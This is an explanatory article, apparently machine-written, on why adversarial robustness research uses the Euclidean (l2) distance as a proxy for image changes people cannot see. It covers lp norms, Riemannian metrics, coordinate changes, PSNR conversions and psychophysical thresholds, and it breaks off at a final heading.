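# The Euclidean metric as a measure of image changes that people cannot see

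## Why does adversarial robustness need a measure of difference between images?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Researchers have studied it most in image classification, where a model gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013, researchers found that they could make accurate classifiers fail by changing a picture so little that the original and altered versions looked the same. Much work since then has tried to build classifiers that give both versions the same label. Researchers need a number for how different two pictures are to state this goal precisely or check whether a classifier meets it. A common choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance taught in school geometry, calculated by treating each picture as a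 list of numbers.

### Pictures as points

A digital colour picture consists of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each picture takes up 3,072 bytes: 1,024 red values row by row, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The values in this order form a vector with n = 3,072 entries, or a point in R^n. Image space is the set of all such points. A grey picture needs only one value per pixel, so the 28 by 28 handwritten digits of MNIST, another standard collection, have n = 784.

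The vector keeps every value, but it records the layout of the picture only in the order of its entries. None of the distances defined below depends on that order. Shuffling the pixels of two pictures in the same way would make both look like noise but leave the distance between them unchanged.

A classifier is a function f from image space to the list of labels. A neural network typically computes one score per label, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and returns the label with the largest number. A classifier therefore divides image space into regions, one for each label. Changing a picture x into a picture z means moving from one point in this space to another, and the difference vector δ = z − x is the perturbation. The label changes when z is in a different region from x.

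### What "close" does in the definition

An adversarial example is an image close to a correctly classified one that the classifier labels differently, so the definition depends on how we measure the difference between images. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define adversarial examples both with and without a limit on this difference. The usual definition requires an image within a small radius ε of a correctly classified test image, where people give both images the same label and the classifier does not. Without the radius, any image that people and the classifier label differently counts, including ordinary mistakes such as a blurred photograph of a truck that the classifier takes for a car. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, similarly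 remark that a wrong label may sound trivial if the new picture does not resemble the old one. Their theorem is therefore about distance. In networks with random weights, and under some conditions on the architecture, adversarial examples lie at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d from the input x, where d is the number of input values, which is essentially as near as such examples can be.

The radius also lets researchers label the new image without asking anyone what it shows. If z is near enough to x, it shows whatever x shows, so it takes the label x already has in the dataset. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compare three definitions of an adversarial example: the classifier's prediction changes, the label it gives the new image is wrong for that image, or that label is wrong for the original.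 These definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation, because such a small change rarely alters the true label.

If adversarial images don't have to lie within a set distance of existing images, people have to check what they show. Song and colleagues used a generative model to draw new digits from scratch, selected those that a classifier got wrong, and had five online workers label each one. One of the classifiers had a mathematical certificate that perturbations within a radius of 0.1 could make it misclassify at most 5.8% of digits. The workers read 88.8% of the new digits that it misclassified as the intended ones. This did not contradict the certificate, which covered only images within that radius of existing ones, because the new digits did not have to lie that close.

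How small the radius should be depends on what it represents, and researchers have not always agreed on that. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They defined it as an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, without mentioning distance. They also separated two limits on an attacker that a radius tends to blur: the attacker may make only changes that nobody could detect by comparing the new image with the original, or may make any change that preserves the content. In an example of the second, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film it off a television screen, and viewers will tolerate the changes.

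*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses the looser criterion that a perturbation must be too small to affect how a person classifies the image. It lets each pixel value change by up to 20 of the 255 levels. A person might well notice such a change and still read the same digit, so a radius chosen this way is little evidence of what people cannot see.

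With a distance d and a radius ε in hand, the demand on the classifier takes one line. A classifier f is ε-robust at x if

f(z) = f(x) for every z with d(x, z) < ε.

The points z that satisfy the inequality form a ball around x, and the whole ball must lie within one label's region. A single exception refutes this claim, which is why so much of the field consists of attacks, procedures that search the ball for an exception. A failed search does not prove the claim, since a better one might succeed. Bastani and colleagues turned the condition into a measurement by taking the smallest ε at which it fails, which is the distance from x to the nearest image with another label.

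The condition does not require f(x) to be correct. A program that labeled every picture "frog" would be ε-robust at every image, for any radius. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly throughout the ball around each image.

The definition also leaves the distance d unspecified. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still sets the problem up this way, with a budget ε, and describes the resulting images as almost indistinguishable from the original to a human observer. For d, it names the two distances that the most popular attacks use, and it attributes that choice to practical reasons.

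### Four sizes for one perturbation

Those distances belong to a family, the lp norms. For p of 1 or more, the lp norm of a perturbation with entries δ₁, …, δₙ is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

As p grows, the largest entry counts for more and more, and in the limit, l∞, it is all that counts. At the other end researchers add l0, the number of entries that are not zero. (Strictly speaking l0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves it unchanged.) Take a picture with only four values and the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

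| Norm | Rule | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | count the non-zero entries | 2 |
| l1 | add up the absolute values | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| l2 | square, add, take the root | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l∞ | take the largest absolute value | 0.4 |

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) lists the older names for the corresponding distances: Hamming for l0, Manhattan for l1, Euclidean for l2 and Chebyshev for l∞.

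The four norms can disagree widely on a real image. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level, 1/255, produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of √3,072/255, or about 0.22. Raising only one value by 55 levels gives almost the same l2 norm. In l∞ the second change is 55 times as large as the first, while in l0 the first is 3,072 times as large as the second. The choice of norm therefore determines which changed image counts as closer to the original, and this ranking is supposed to match what a person would see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that most work in the field implicitly assumes this match, using lp norms as a proxy for human perception.

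### How the norms came into use

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Most people in computer vision expected a good network to keep giving the correct class within some small enough radius of a training image. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label l. Formally, they minimised ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r kept between 0 and 1 so that the result was still an image. This problem is hard to solve exactly when f is a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error on the label l, and searched for the weight that gave the closest image with that label.

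It worked for every network they tried and for every sample. They reported the size of each perturbation as its root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the l2 norm divided by √n. For 64 randomly chosen examples against AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs, the average was 0.0065, or less than two levels out of 255. The small networks they trained on MNIST needed larger changes, averaging between 0.058 (an l2 norm of about 1.6) and 0.14.

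Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to the digits with an RMS change of about 1, many times larger than that of their adversarial perturbations. The digits became hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly, compared with none of its adversarial examples. So a perturbation's effect on a network depends heavily on its direction, and its length alone predicts little. They did not investigate whether direction matters in the same way to people. They called their perturbations imperceptible and printed the pictures for readers to judge, but ran no test with observers.

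In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for the l∞ norm instead of the Euclidean norm. Their argument starts from the limited precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that, the change is lost when the image is stored, and a classifier should not respond to it. This condition limits the size of the largest entry, which is the l∞ norm.

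The second half of the argument explains why networks respond all the same. Consider a model that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 1.2. It grows in proportion to n, while the l∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large the picture is. (Its l2 norm is ε√n, so by Euclidean distance the same one-level change counts as bigger in a bigger picture.)

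The argument from storage strictly covers only changes of less than one level, but Goodfellow and colleagues used much larger ones. On MNIST they set ε = 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. They justified changes of this size by saying that each pixel of a digit roughly means "ink" or "no ink", and that people still read the digits without difficulty. This justification again relies on the looser standard, which allows a visible change as long as the content survives.

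By 2016 three of the norms, l0, l2 and l∞, were in regular use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced a separate attack for each and tested them against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. All three attacks succeeded every time, whereas earlier attacks had succeeded 0.5% of the time. Against the defended CIFAR-10 network, with randomly chosen target labels, the l0 attack changed 15 pixels on average, the l2 attack made changes with an average l2 norm of 0.60, and the l∞ attack's largest change to any value averaged about 0.023.

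Based on earlier work, they considered lp norms reasonable approximations of human perception, but added that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. They declined to say which metric was best and left the construction of a good one to future research. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that most papers still use l2 or l∞.

### The Euclidean choice, stated outright

The method in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye, 2024) compares lengths in image space with lengths in the space of a classifier's output probabilities. Each space therefore needs a Riemannian metric, a rule that gives the length of a small step from any point. The paper states explicitly, as others mostly had not, that the metric for image space should formalise the idea that two close points are "indistinguishable" from a human perspective, or from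 another relevant perspective. It describes the Euclidean metric, whose distance is the l2 norm of the difference between two points, as a natural choice.

There are two claims here. The first is that, for some radius, an observer cannot tell an image from any other image within that Euclidean distance of it, however the difference is spread over the picture. Only experiments with observers can settle this. The second is that the Euclidean metric is a particularly simple Riemannian metric, so the tools of geometry apply to it directly. Mathematicians can check this on paper, and it would be true even if the first claim were false.

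Shi-Garrier and colleagues do not rely much on the first claim. When they attack their own model, they use l∞, partly because they think it corresponds more closely than l2 to the human notion of indistinguishable images. But no Riemannian metric produces the l∞ distance, so their method cannot use it. Instead, they choose a Euclidean ball large enough to contain the l∞ ball, which means multiplying the radius by √n, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST, an l∞ radius of 0.2 becomes a Euclidean radius of 0.2 × 28 = 5.6. This larger ball also contains images in which 31 of the 784 pixels have gone from black to white, a change that people would easily see.

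## How is the Euclidean metric written in coordinates, and how does it give the l2 norm?

Shi-Garrier and colleagues equip image space with a Riemannian metric, but they state their condition for a robust classifier using only the l2 norm. The norm can be derived from the metric with a little calculus. The vocabulary is harder to follow than the derivation, because papers on robustness use "Euclidean" and "metric" for three different mathematical objects.

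### A norm, a distance and a metric

A norm takes one vector and returns its size: for the perturbation (0.03, −0.04), the l2 norm is 0.05.

A distance function takes two points and returns how far apart they are. Gruffaz and Sassen (2025), in *Riemannian Metric Learning*, list the conditions it must meet: the distance is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Every norm defines a distance between two points, which is the norm of their difference. Mathematicians also call any distance function a "metric", so a paper can refer to "the l∞ metric" without involving Riemannian geometry.

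A Riemannian metric takes a point and two vectors at that point, and returns their inner product, a number that yields both lengths and angles. The vectors are tangent vectors, the velocities with which a moving point can leave x. A point in R^n can leave in any direction, so the tangent vectors at an image x form another copy of R^n, and every perturbation of x is one of them. In coordinates, a Riemannian metric amounts to a symmetric matrix M(x) at each point, with

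g(v, w) = vᵀM(x)w,

and the length of v is the square root of vᵀM(x)v. The matrix must vary smoothly with x and give every vector except zero a positive length. For the Euclidean metric, M(x) is the identity matrix at every x, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That leaves the ordinary dot product:

g(v, w) = vᵀw = v₁w₁ + … + vₙwₙ.

Some papers, such as *Hermite-Birkhoff interpolation on scattered data on the sphere and other manifolds* (2017), write the Euclidean metric entry by entry as gᵢⱼ = δᵢⱼ. Here δᵢⱼ is a standard symbol for the entries of the identity matrix and is unrelated to the perturbation δ.

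Because the matrix's diagonal entries are equal, a change of 0.01 counts the same in every value, whether red or blue, in the centre or in a corner. The zeros off the diagonal mean that changes to two pixels never reinforce or cancel each other. If the off-diagonal entries for a pair of grey pixels were 0.5 instead, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04) would have length 0.036, and (0.03, 0.04), which brightens both pixels, would have length 0.061. Under the Euclidean metric both have length 0.05. The matrix is also the same at every x, so a given perturbation has the same length whether it is added to a picture of a clear sky or of a gravel path.

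Researchers can use more than one metric on image space. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) limit an attack by its Euclidean length, as a stand-in for the sensitivity of an eye or another sensor. They measure the attack's effect with a second metric, which they pull back from the classifier.

### From the metric to the distance

Take two pictures of two grey pixels each, x₁ = (0.20, 0.60) and x₂ = (0.23, 0.56). The metric measures vectors at a single point, so a distance between two points needs something that joins them. Imagine x₁ changing gradually into x₂, so that at time t, running from 0 to 1, the picture is γ(t). Its velocity γ′(t) is a tangent vector at γ(t), whose length is the speed of the change, and adding up the speed over time gives the length of the curve:

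L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ M(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt.

The Riemannian distance from x₁ to x₂ is the greatest lower bound of the lengths L(γ) of all curves γ that join them. In most cases of interest, this is the length of the shortest curve.

With the identity matrix, the expression under the integral becomes ‖γ′(t)‖₂. The straight line γ(t) = x₁ + t(x₂ − x₁) has the constant velocity (0.03, −0.04), so its length is 0.05. To see that no other curve is shorter, let u be the vector of length 1 that points from x₁ towards x₂, here (0.6, −0.8). At each moment, the part of the velocity that lies along u is uᵀγ′(t), which can never exceed the full speed ‖γ′(t)‖₂. Over the whole journey, the left-hand quantity adds up to uᵀ(x₂ − x₁), which equals ‖x₂ − x₁‖₂, and the right-hand quantity adds up to the length of the curve. So every curve is at least as long as the straight line, and

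d(x₁, x₂) = ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂.

Changing the first pixel and then the second takes a route of length 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. Alternating between the two pixels in a thousand tiny steps produces a staircase that is almost indistinguishable from the straight line on a graph, but its length is still 0.07. The textbook *What is differential geometry* (2020) makes the same point with staircases of length 2 that approach the diagonal of a unit square, which has length √2.

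The l∞ distance cannot arise in this way, which is why Shi-Garrier and colleagues had to leave it out of their geometry. Lengths that come from an inner product obey the parallelogram law,

‖v + w‖² + ‖v − w‖² = 2‖v‖² + 2‖w‖².

If v brightens the first pixel by 0.1 and w brightens the second by 0.1, both sides of the parallelogram law equal 0.04 in l2. In l∞, v + w and v − w each have size 0.1, so the left side is 0.02 and the right side is still 0.04. For a Riemannian distance, the ratio of the two sides must approach 1 as the vectors shrink, whatever the matrices M(x), but in l∞ the right side is still twice the left after v and w are divided by a thousand.

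### What "induced from R^n" means

Shi-Garrier and colleagues describe their metric as the Euclidean metric that R^n induces on X, the set of inputs the classifier accepts. The induced metric keeps the same dot product but allows only curves that stay inside X. This can rule out the straight line between two points, so the induced distance is at least the l2 norm of their difference.

For pictures, X is normally the box of all vectors with entries between 0 and 1, and the induced distance equals the straight-line distance. The straight line between two pictures is a cross-fade. At time t, each pixel value is (1 − t) times the old value plus t times the new one. This lies between the two values, so the whole line stays in the box. Sets that contain the line between any two of their points are called convex. *What is differential geometry* includes an exercise to prove that a closed subset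 of three-dimensional space is convex exactly when the two distances agree on it.

Some Euclidean balls around points in the box extend outside it. A black pixel in an MNIST digit has the value 0, and a perturbation of length 0.1 can change it to −0.1, which is not a valid pixel value. The ball in Shi-Garrier and colleagues' definition includes such points, so robustness on the whole ball is a slightly stricter requirement than robustness on valid images alone. Szegedy and colleagues excluded these points from their search by keeping every value between 0 and 1.

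An 8-bit file allows only 256 values per entry, so the pictures it can store are isolated points in the box. Any continuous curve between two different pictures passes through points that the file cannot store, so by the strict definition their induced distance would be infinite. Researchers avoid this by measuring distance in the surrounding box.

On a curved subset, the induced distance can be noticeably longer than the l2 norm. Opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in the plane and π, or about 3.14, along the circle. The gap shrinks quickly as the points get closer, and at an angle of 10 degrees the two distances are 0.1743 and 0.1745. Gruffaz and Sassen use the circle to show that a Riemannian metric reflects only the short-range behaviour of a distance. If one extracts a metric from the second derivatives of the straight-line distance between points on the circle, that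 metric gives the distance along the circle.

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, studied rotations and other geometric transformations of a photograph. The transformed versions of one photograph form a curved surface in image space, which inherits its metric from that space. The straight line between a photograph and its rotated copy leaves this surface at once, because the images along the line are cross-fades that show both versions on top of each other. Kanbak and colleagues therefore measured a transformation by the length of the shortest curve within the surface, and divided it by the norm of the photograph to compare different photographs.

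A route between two pictures can be much longer than the l2 distance between them. Suppose a single white pixel on a black background moves ten places to the right, one place at a time. Each step has an l2 length of √2, so the whole route is about 14.1 long. But the first and last pictures are only √2, or about 1.41, apart, the same as after one step.

### Changing the coordinates

A picture with two grey pixels a and b can be described equally well by their scaled sum and difference, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, instead of by the pixel values themselves. In these coordinates the example pictures are (0.566, −0.283) and (0.559, −0.233), to three decimals. The perturbation becomes (−0.0071, 0.0495), and its l2 norm is still 0.05.

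The length stays the same because the matrix Q of this change of coordinates satisfies QᵀQ = I. The new perturbation is Qδ, and its squared length is (Qδ)ᵀ(Qδ) = δᵀQᵀQδ = δᵀδ. Matrices with this property are called orthogonal, and they are the only linear maps that preserve every Euclidean distance. Shuffling the pixels is an orthogonal map that also preserves the l1 and l∞ norms, but not all orthogonal maps do. For this perturbation, taking the sum and difference reduces the l1 norm from 0.07 to 0.057 and raises the l∞ norm from 0.04 to 0.0495.

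The Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of brightness from coarse to fine, is also a change of this type, with complex numbers in place of real ones. For two pixels, it is the sum and difference above. Wang and Bovik, who work on measuring image quality, note that the sum of squared errors is a natural definition of the energy of an error, and that any orthogonal transformation preserves it. The Fourier transform preserves it only when scaled by a factor of 1/√n, which many programs leave out, making lengths √n times too large. With this factor, a faint coarse wave and a faint fine wave with the same energy are equally long perturbations.

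Stretching the coordinates does change lengths. Before a picture enters a network, a program usually subtracts the average value of each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect the distance between two pictures, because it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leaving out the subtraction, dividing by 0.25, a typical rounded value, turns the example pictures into (0.80, 2.40) and (0.92, 2.24). The perturbation is now (0.12, −0.16), with an l2 norm of 0.20, although the pictures are the same.

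To get the old length back, the metric matrix has to change with the coordinates, from I to 0.25² · I = 0.0625 · I. The squared length is then 0.0625 × 0.04 = 0.0025, so the length is 0.05. In general, if the new coordinates are y = Lx for an invertible matrix L, the identity matrix in x becomes (L⁻¹)ᵀL⁻¹ in y. Gruffaz and Sassen explain that using the plain l2 norm after a linear map L is the same as using the matrix LᵀL before it. Someone who applies the l2 norm to the divided values is therefore using the matrix 16 · I on the original pixels, perhaps without noticing.

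In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to a picture and certify an l2 radius within which the classifier's answer cannot change. They added the noise first and made standardisation part of the network, so that the certified radii referred to the original pixel values. For CIFAR-10, they divided red, green and blue by 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010. A radius of 0.5 on the original 0-to-1 scale corresponds to about 2.5 after this division, and to 127.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Because the three divisors differ slightly, a ball in the standardised values is a slightly flattened ellipsoid in the original ones.

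When the change of coordinates is not linear, the matrix also depends on the picture. A display turns a stored value v into light roughly in proportion to v^2.2. The example pictures are about 0.047 apart in emitted light, close to the 0.05 between their stored values. But the darker pixel now contributes a change of 0.010 and the brighter one a change of 0.046, instead of 0.03 and 0.04. In stored values, this metric has a diagonal matrix whose entry for a pixel of value v is (2.2 · v^1.2)², which is about 0.10 for the darker pixel of x₁ and 1.42 for the brighter one. So a metric that is Euclidean for light is not Euclidean for stored values, and choosing the identity matrix always involves choosing units.

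### What a radius means in grey levels

An l2 norm is hard to picture, because it combines the size of the changes with their number. The RMS change is easier to read: it is the amount by which every value would change if the perturbation were spread evenly. Engineers who compress or transmit pictures more often quote the mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMS change, or the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the same number in decibels. For values between 0 and 1:

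RMS = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

MSE = ‖δ‖₂² / n

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

The two example pictures have an RMS change of 0.035, an MSE of 0.00125 and a PSNR of 29.0 decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference, and halving the l2 norm adds about 6 decibels. The average perturbation with which Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet has an RMS change of 0.0065 and a PSNR of about 43.7 decibels. For pictures of a fixed size, the l2 norm, RMS change, MSE and PSNR each determine the others, so setting a minimum PSNR is equivalent to requiring the changed picture to lie within a Euclidean ball around the original.

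The table converts several radii. It includes ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels.

| Pictures | n | l2 radius | RMS change | Levels out of 255 | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5.6 | 0.200 | 51 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.0090 | 2.3 | 40.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6 | 0.108 | 27.6 | 19.3 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 57.8 |
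| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3 | 0.0077 | 2.0 | 42.2 |

The same radius of 0.5 allows an even change to be seven times as large on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, because an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values and √49 = 7. Similarly, if each pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture and in an altered copy is replaced with a 7 by 7 block of the same colour, the l2 distance between the two grows sevenfold, although corresponding pixels still differ by the same amount. To allow the same change per value, an l2 radius has to grow with √n, while an l∞ radius can stay the same. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) uses this difference to explain why its measurements separated attacked ImageNet pictures from untouched ones well in l0 and l2, but only moderately in l∞.

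An 8-bit file also cannot store a change of 0.33 levels, because it records only whole levels. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker who saves the picture as an 8-bit file can alter at most 16,256 of the 150,528 values, about 11%. On CIFAR-10, the same radius is enough to change every value by two levels.

### Converting between l2 and l∞

For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

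The left inequality holds because the largest squared entry is one of the terms in the sum of squares. The right inequality holds because the sum of n terms is at most n times the largest term. For the example pictures, the inequalities are 0.04 ≤ 0.05 ≤ 0.057. The two norms are equal when only one value changes, and they are furthest apart when all the values change by the same amount.

A common l∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight levels. By the right-hand inequality, it allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. An attack that changes every value by eight levels, as in the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, reaches this maximum. Uniform random noise between −8 and 8 levels typically has an l2 norm of about 1.0. On ImageNet, the maximum l2 norm for the same radius is about 12.2.

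Shi-Garrier and colleagues relied on this inequality when they multiplied their l∞ radius by √n. The inequality gives a much weaker guarantee when converting an l2 bound to an l∞ bound. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture with an l2 norm below 0.5 will withstand every perturbation with an l∞ norm below 0.5/√3,072, which is the 2.3 levels in the table. The l2 result doesn't guarantee any larger l∞ bound.

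Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, used the gap between the norms to argue against l2. He compared an image with noisy versions of itself and with images from other classes. Uniform noise within an l∞ limit had a larger l2 norm than most of the changes that turned the image into a member of another class. An l2 ball large enough to contain the noise would therefore also contain images for which the original label is wrong. The l0 and l1 norms did no better in this example, but Goodfellow thought they could in others, and he was mainly criticizing l2.

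The trouble is that small changes to many values can have the same l2 norm as large changes to a few. An l2 norm of 0.5 allows equal changes of 0.5/√k in k values. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this is 2.3 levels in every value, about 13 levels in 100 values, 74 levels in each of the three values of one pixel, or 127.5 levels, half the range, in a single value. The PSNR is 40.9 decibels in every case. Raising every value by 2.3 levels makes the whole picture very slightly lighter, while raising all three values of one black pixel by 74 levels puts a dark grey dot on it.

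## What does it mean for a person to find two images indistinguishable?

Whether anyone would notice that dark grey dot depends on who is looking, on what screen, for how long, and what the experimenter asks them to do. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, has dealt with such questions since the 19th century. Psychophysicists prefer to count how often people can pick out a difference rather than ask them whether they see one.

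### Picking out the changed picture

Some people say "different" on a faint hunch and others only when they are certain, so two observers with equally good eyes can give opposite answers about the same pair of images. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, observers don't have to decide how sure they must be before saying "different". Each trial usually contains two stimuli, one of them the target, and the participant has to choose one (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017, *Psychophysical measurements in children*). With pictures, the experimenter might show the original, then two more pictures, and ask which of the two has changed. Someone who sees no difference can only guess, and will be right about half the time.

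The experimenter repeats this with changes of different sizes and plots the share of correct answers against size. The resulting curve is the psychometric function, which for trained observers usually has an S shape. The just-noticeable difference (JND), or threshold, is the size at which the curve reaches a chosen level, most often 75% correct. Witton and colleagues model the curve with a Weibull function, and for a 75% threshold their formula reduces to

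p(x) = 1 − ½ · 2^(−(x/t)^β),

where x is the size of the change, t is the JND and β sets how steeply the curve rises. It gives 50% at x = 0 and 75% at x = t, whatever β is.

People can therefore detect changes below the JND, but less reliably. At half the JND, an observer is right 65% of the time if β = 1, which is roughly the value for trained adults comparing the pitch of two tones, and 54% of the time if β = 3. If two images were strictly indistinguishable, the observer would be right exactly 50% of the time, which no finite experiment can establish. After 100 trials the standard error is five percentage points, and it takes about 600 trials before a true rate of 54% is two standard errors above 50%.

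The 75% level is a convention. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, which measures depth vision, puts the JND at 76%. Researchers short of time often use a staircase, which makes the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after each mistake. It settles at 70.7% correct, where the chance of two correct answers in a row is one half (0.707² = 0.5). The JND also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. In *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, two curves that look the same when plotted give JNDs of 76.9 and 90.8 milliseconds, a difference of 18%.

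Each just-noticeable difference (JND) determines the value of uᵀM(x)u for one direction u, where M(x) is the metric matrix at image x and u has l2 length 1. If an observer just notices a change in direction u when its l2 length reaches t, then setting the perceived length of a JND to 1 gives uᵀM(x)u = 1/t². Using the Euclidean metric to represent what people see assumes that t is the same in every direction and at every image.

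Nobody could check that claim exhaustively, because M(x) has about 4.7 million independent entries for a CIFAR-10 picture. Measuring just one direction for one observer would take about 500 trials, since Witton and colleagues estimate that an accurate psychometric function takes perhaps more than 100 trials at each of at least five sizes of change.

### What the answer depends on

Observers differ in attention as well as eyesight. Witton and colleagues report that trained adults lapse on fewer than 5% of trials, while children aged 7 to 12 got 19% of deliberately easy trials wrong in a test of pitch. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people notice a difference also depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look for one.

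Whether a person can see a change depends just as much on the viewing conditions. A screen pixel 0.25 mm wide covers about 1.7 minutes of arc from half a metre away and 0.4 from two metres. People with normal sight resolve details of about one minute of arc, so a single-pixel dot that is plain at a desk can blur into its surroundings across a room. A CIFAR-10 picture at its native size would be only 8 mm wide on such a screen, which is why papers print them enlarged. The dot in the earlier example has a value of 74 out of 255, which a typical display shows at less than 7% of its full light output. In a sunny room, reflections off the glass could easily hide it.

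Whether a person notices a change also depends on whether and how the original is shown. If the two images alternate in the same place without a pause, a changed dot flickers and attracts attention. People can miss far larger changes when a blank screen separates the images, an effect psychologists call change blindness.

The same stimulus can lead to different conclusions about what people perceive, depending on the task. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied recordings that earlier researchers had called unintelligible. Those researchers had distorted the recordings so that a speech-recognition program still recognized the words but no listener could write them down. Lepori and Firestone made 54 phrases by the same method, played each one forwards and backwards, and found that listeners could tell which version contained English. In later experiments, listeners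 also supplied the last word of familiar phrases and solved simple sums that they heard only in distorted form. Asking people to describe what they noticed would probably underestimate their sensitivity to changed pictures too.

### Three claims under one word

Papers on robustness use "indistinguishable" and its near-synonyms for at least three different claims:

- The person cannot tell the two images apart when both are in view.
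- The person, seeing only the changed image, does not notice that anyone has altered it.
- The person gives both images the same label.

The first and third claims match the two limits on an attacker that Gilmer and colleagues separated. They reserve "indistinguishable" for the first because the word emphasizes the comparison with the starting image. They call an input that fits the second claim non-suspicious, and an attacker can make one from scratch, without a starting image.

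*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) contains an image of a 6 that becomes a 5 when a single pixel is changed. The change is less than 1% in l2, but it closes or opens just enough of the figure to turn one digit into the other. Anyone who sees the two images together can tell them apart and gives them different labels, but someone who sees only the altered one sees a 5 and has no reason to suspect a change. An alteration can also be noticeable without affecting the label. The dark grey dot, in the middle of a plain black background, would look like a flaw even to someone who had never seen the original, but that person would still recognize a truck in front of the background.

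Failing to tell the images apart is the strictest of these claims, and it limits how differently a person can label them. Suppose a person reads the original as a 6 in a fraction a of looks, and the changed picture as a 6 in a smaller fraction b. When asked which picture is the original, the person could choose whichever looks like a 6, and guess if both do or neither does. If the looks are independent, this strategy is right in ½ + (a − b)/2 of trials. So if the person's best possible score is 54%, a and b can differ by at most 8 percentage points. At the usual threshold of 75%, they can differ by up to 50 points, so a change of one JND could in principle turn a picture that someone always reads as a 6 into one that they read as a 6 only half the time.

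Experimenters sometimes report that people cannot tell two images apart when they tested only whether the images look equally realistic. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of altering their values. In its user study, 93 people saw an altered photograph next to the original for two seconds and then chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered version in 47% of 2,740 answers, and the paper concludes that such images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones. But people could see that two photographs differ and still choose each equally often, because both look real. The result supports the claim that the altered photographs would not arouse suspicion, but it does not show whether people could tell them from the originals.

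*SoK* (2024) defines a "human-like distinguisher", which has the abilities of a person or of any human-made system. It also requires that human reviewers be unable to tell that an image is adversarial, which is a judgement about one image. The paper treats its strict definition of indistinguishability as a target for the field and offers a looser notion, stealth, for practical use.

Other researchers leave perception out of the definition of an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) argues that the definition cannot require changes to be imperceptible. If it did, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because changing what a person calls a picture means changing what that person perceives. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need a strictly indistinguishable change and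 found no compelling case.

### Matching does not carry over

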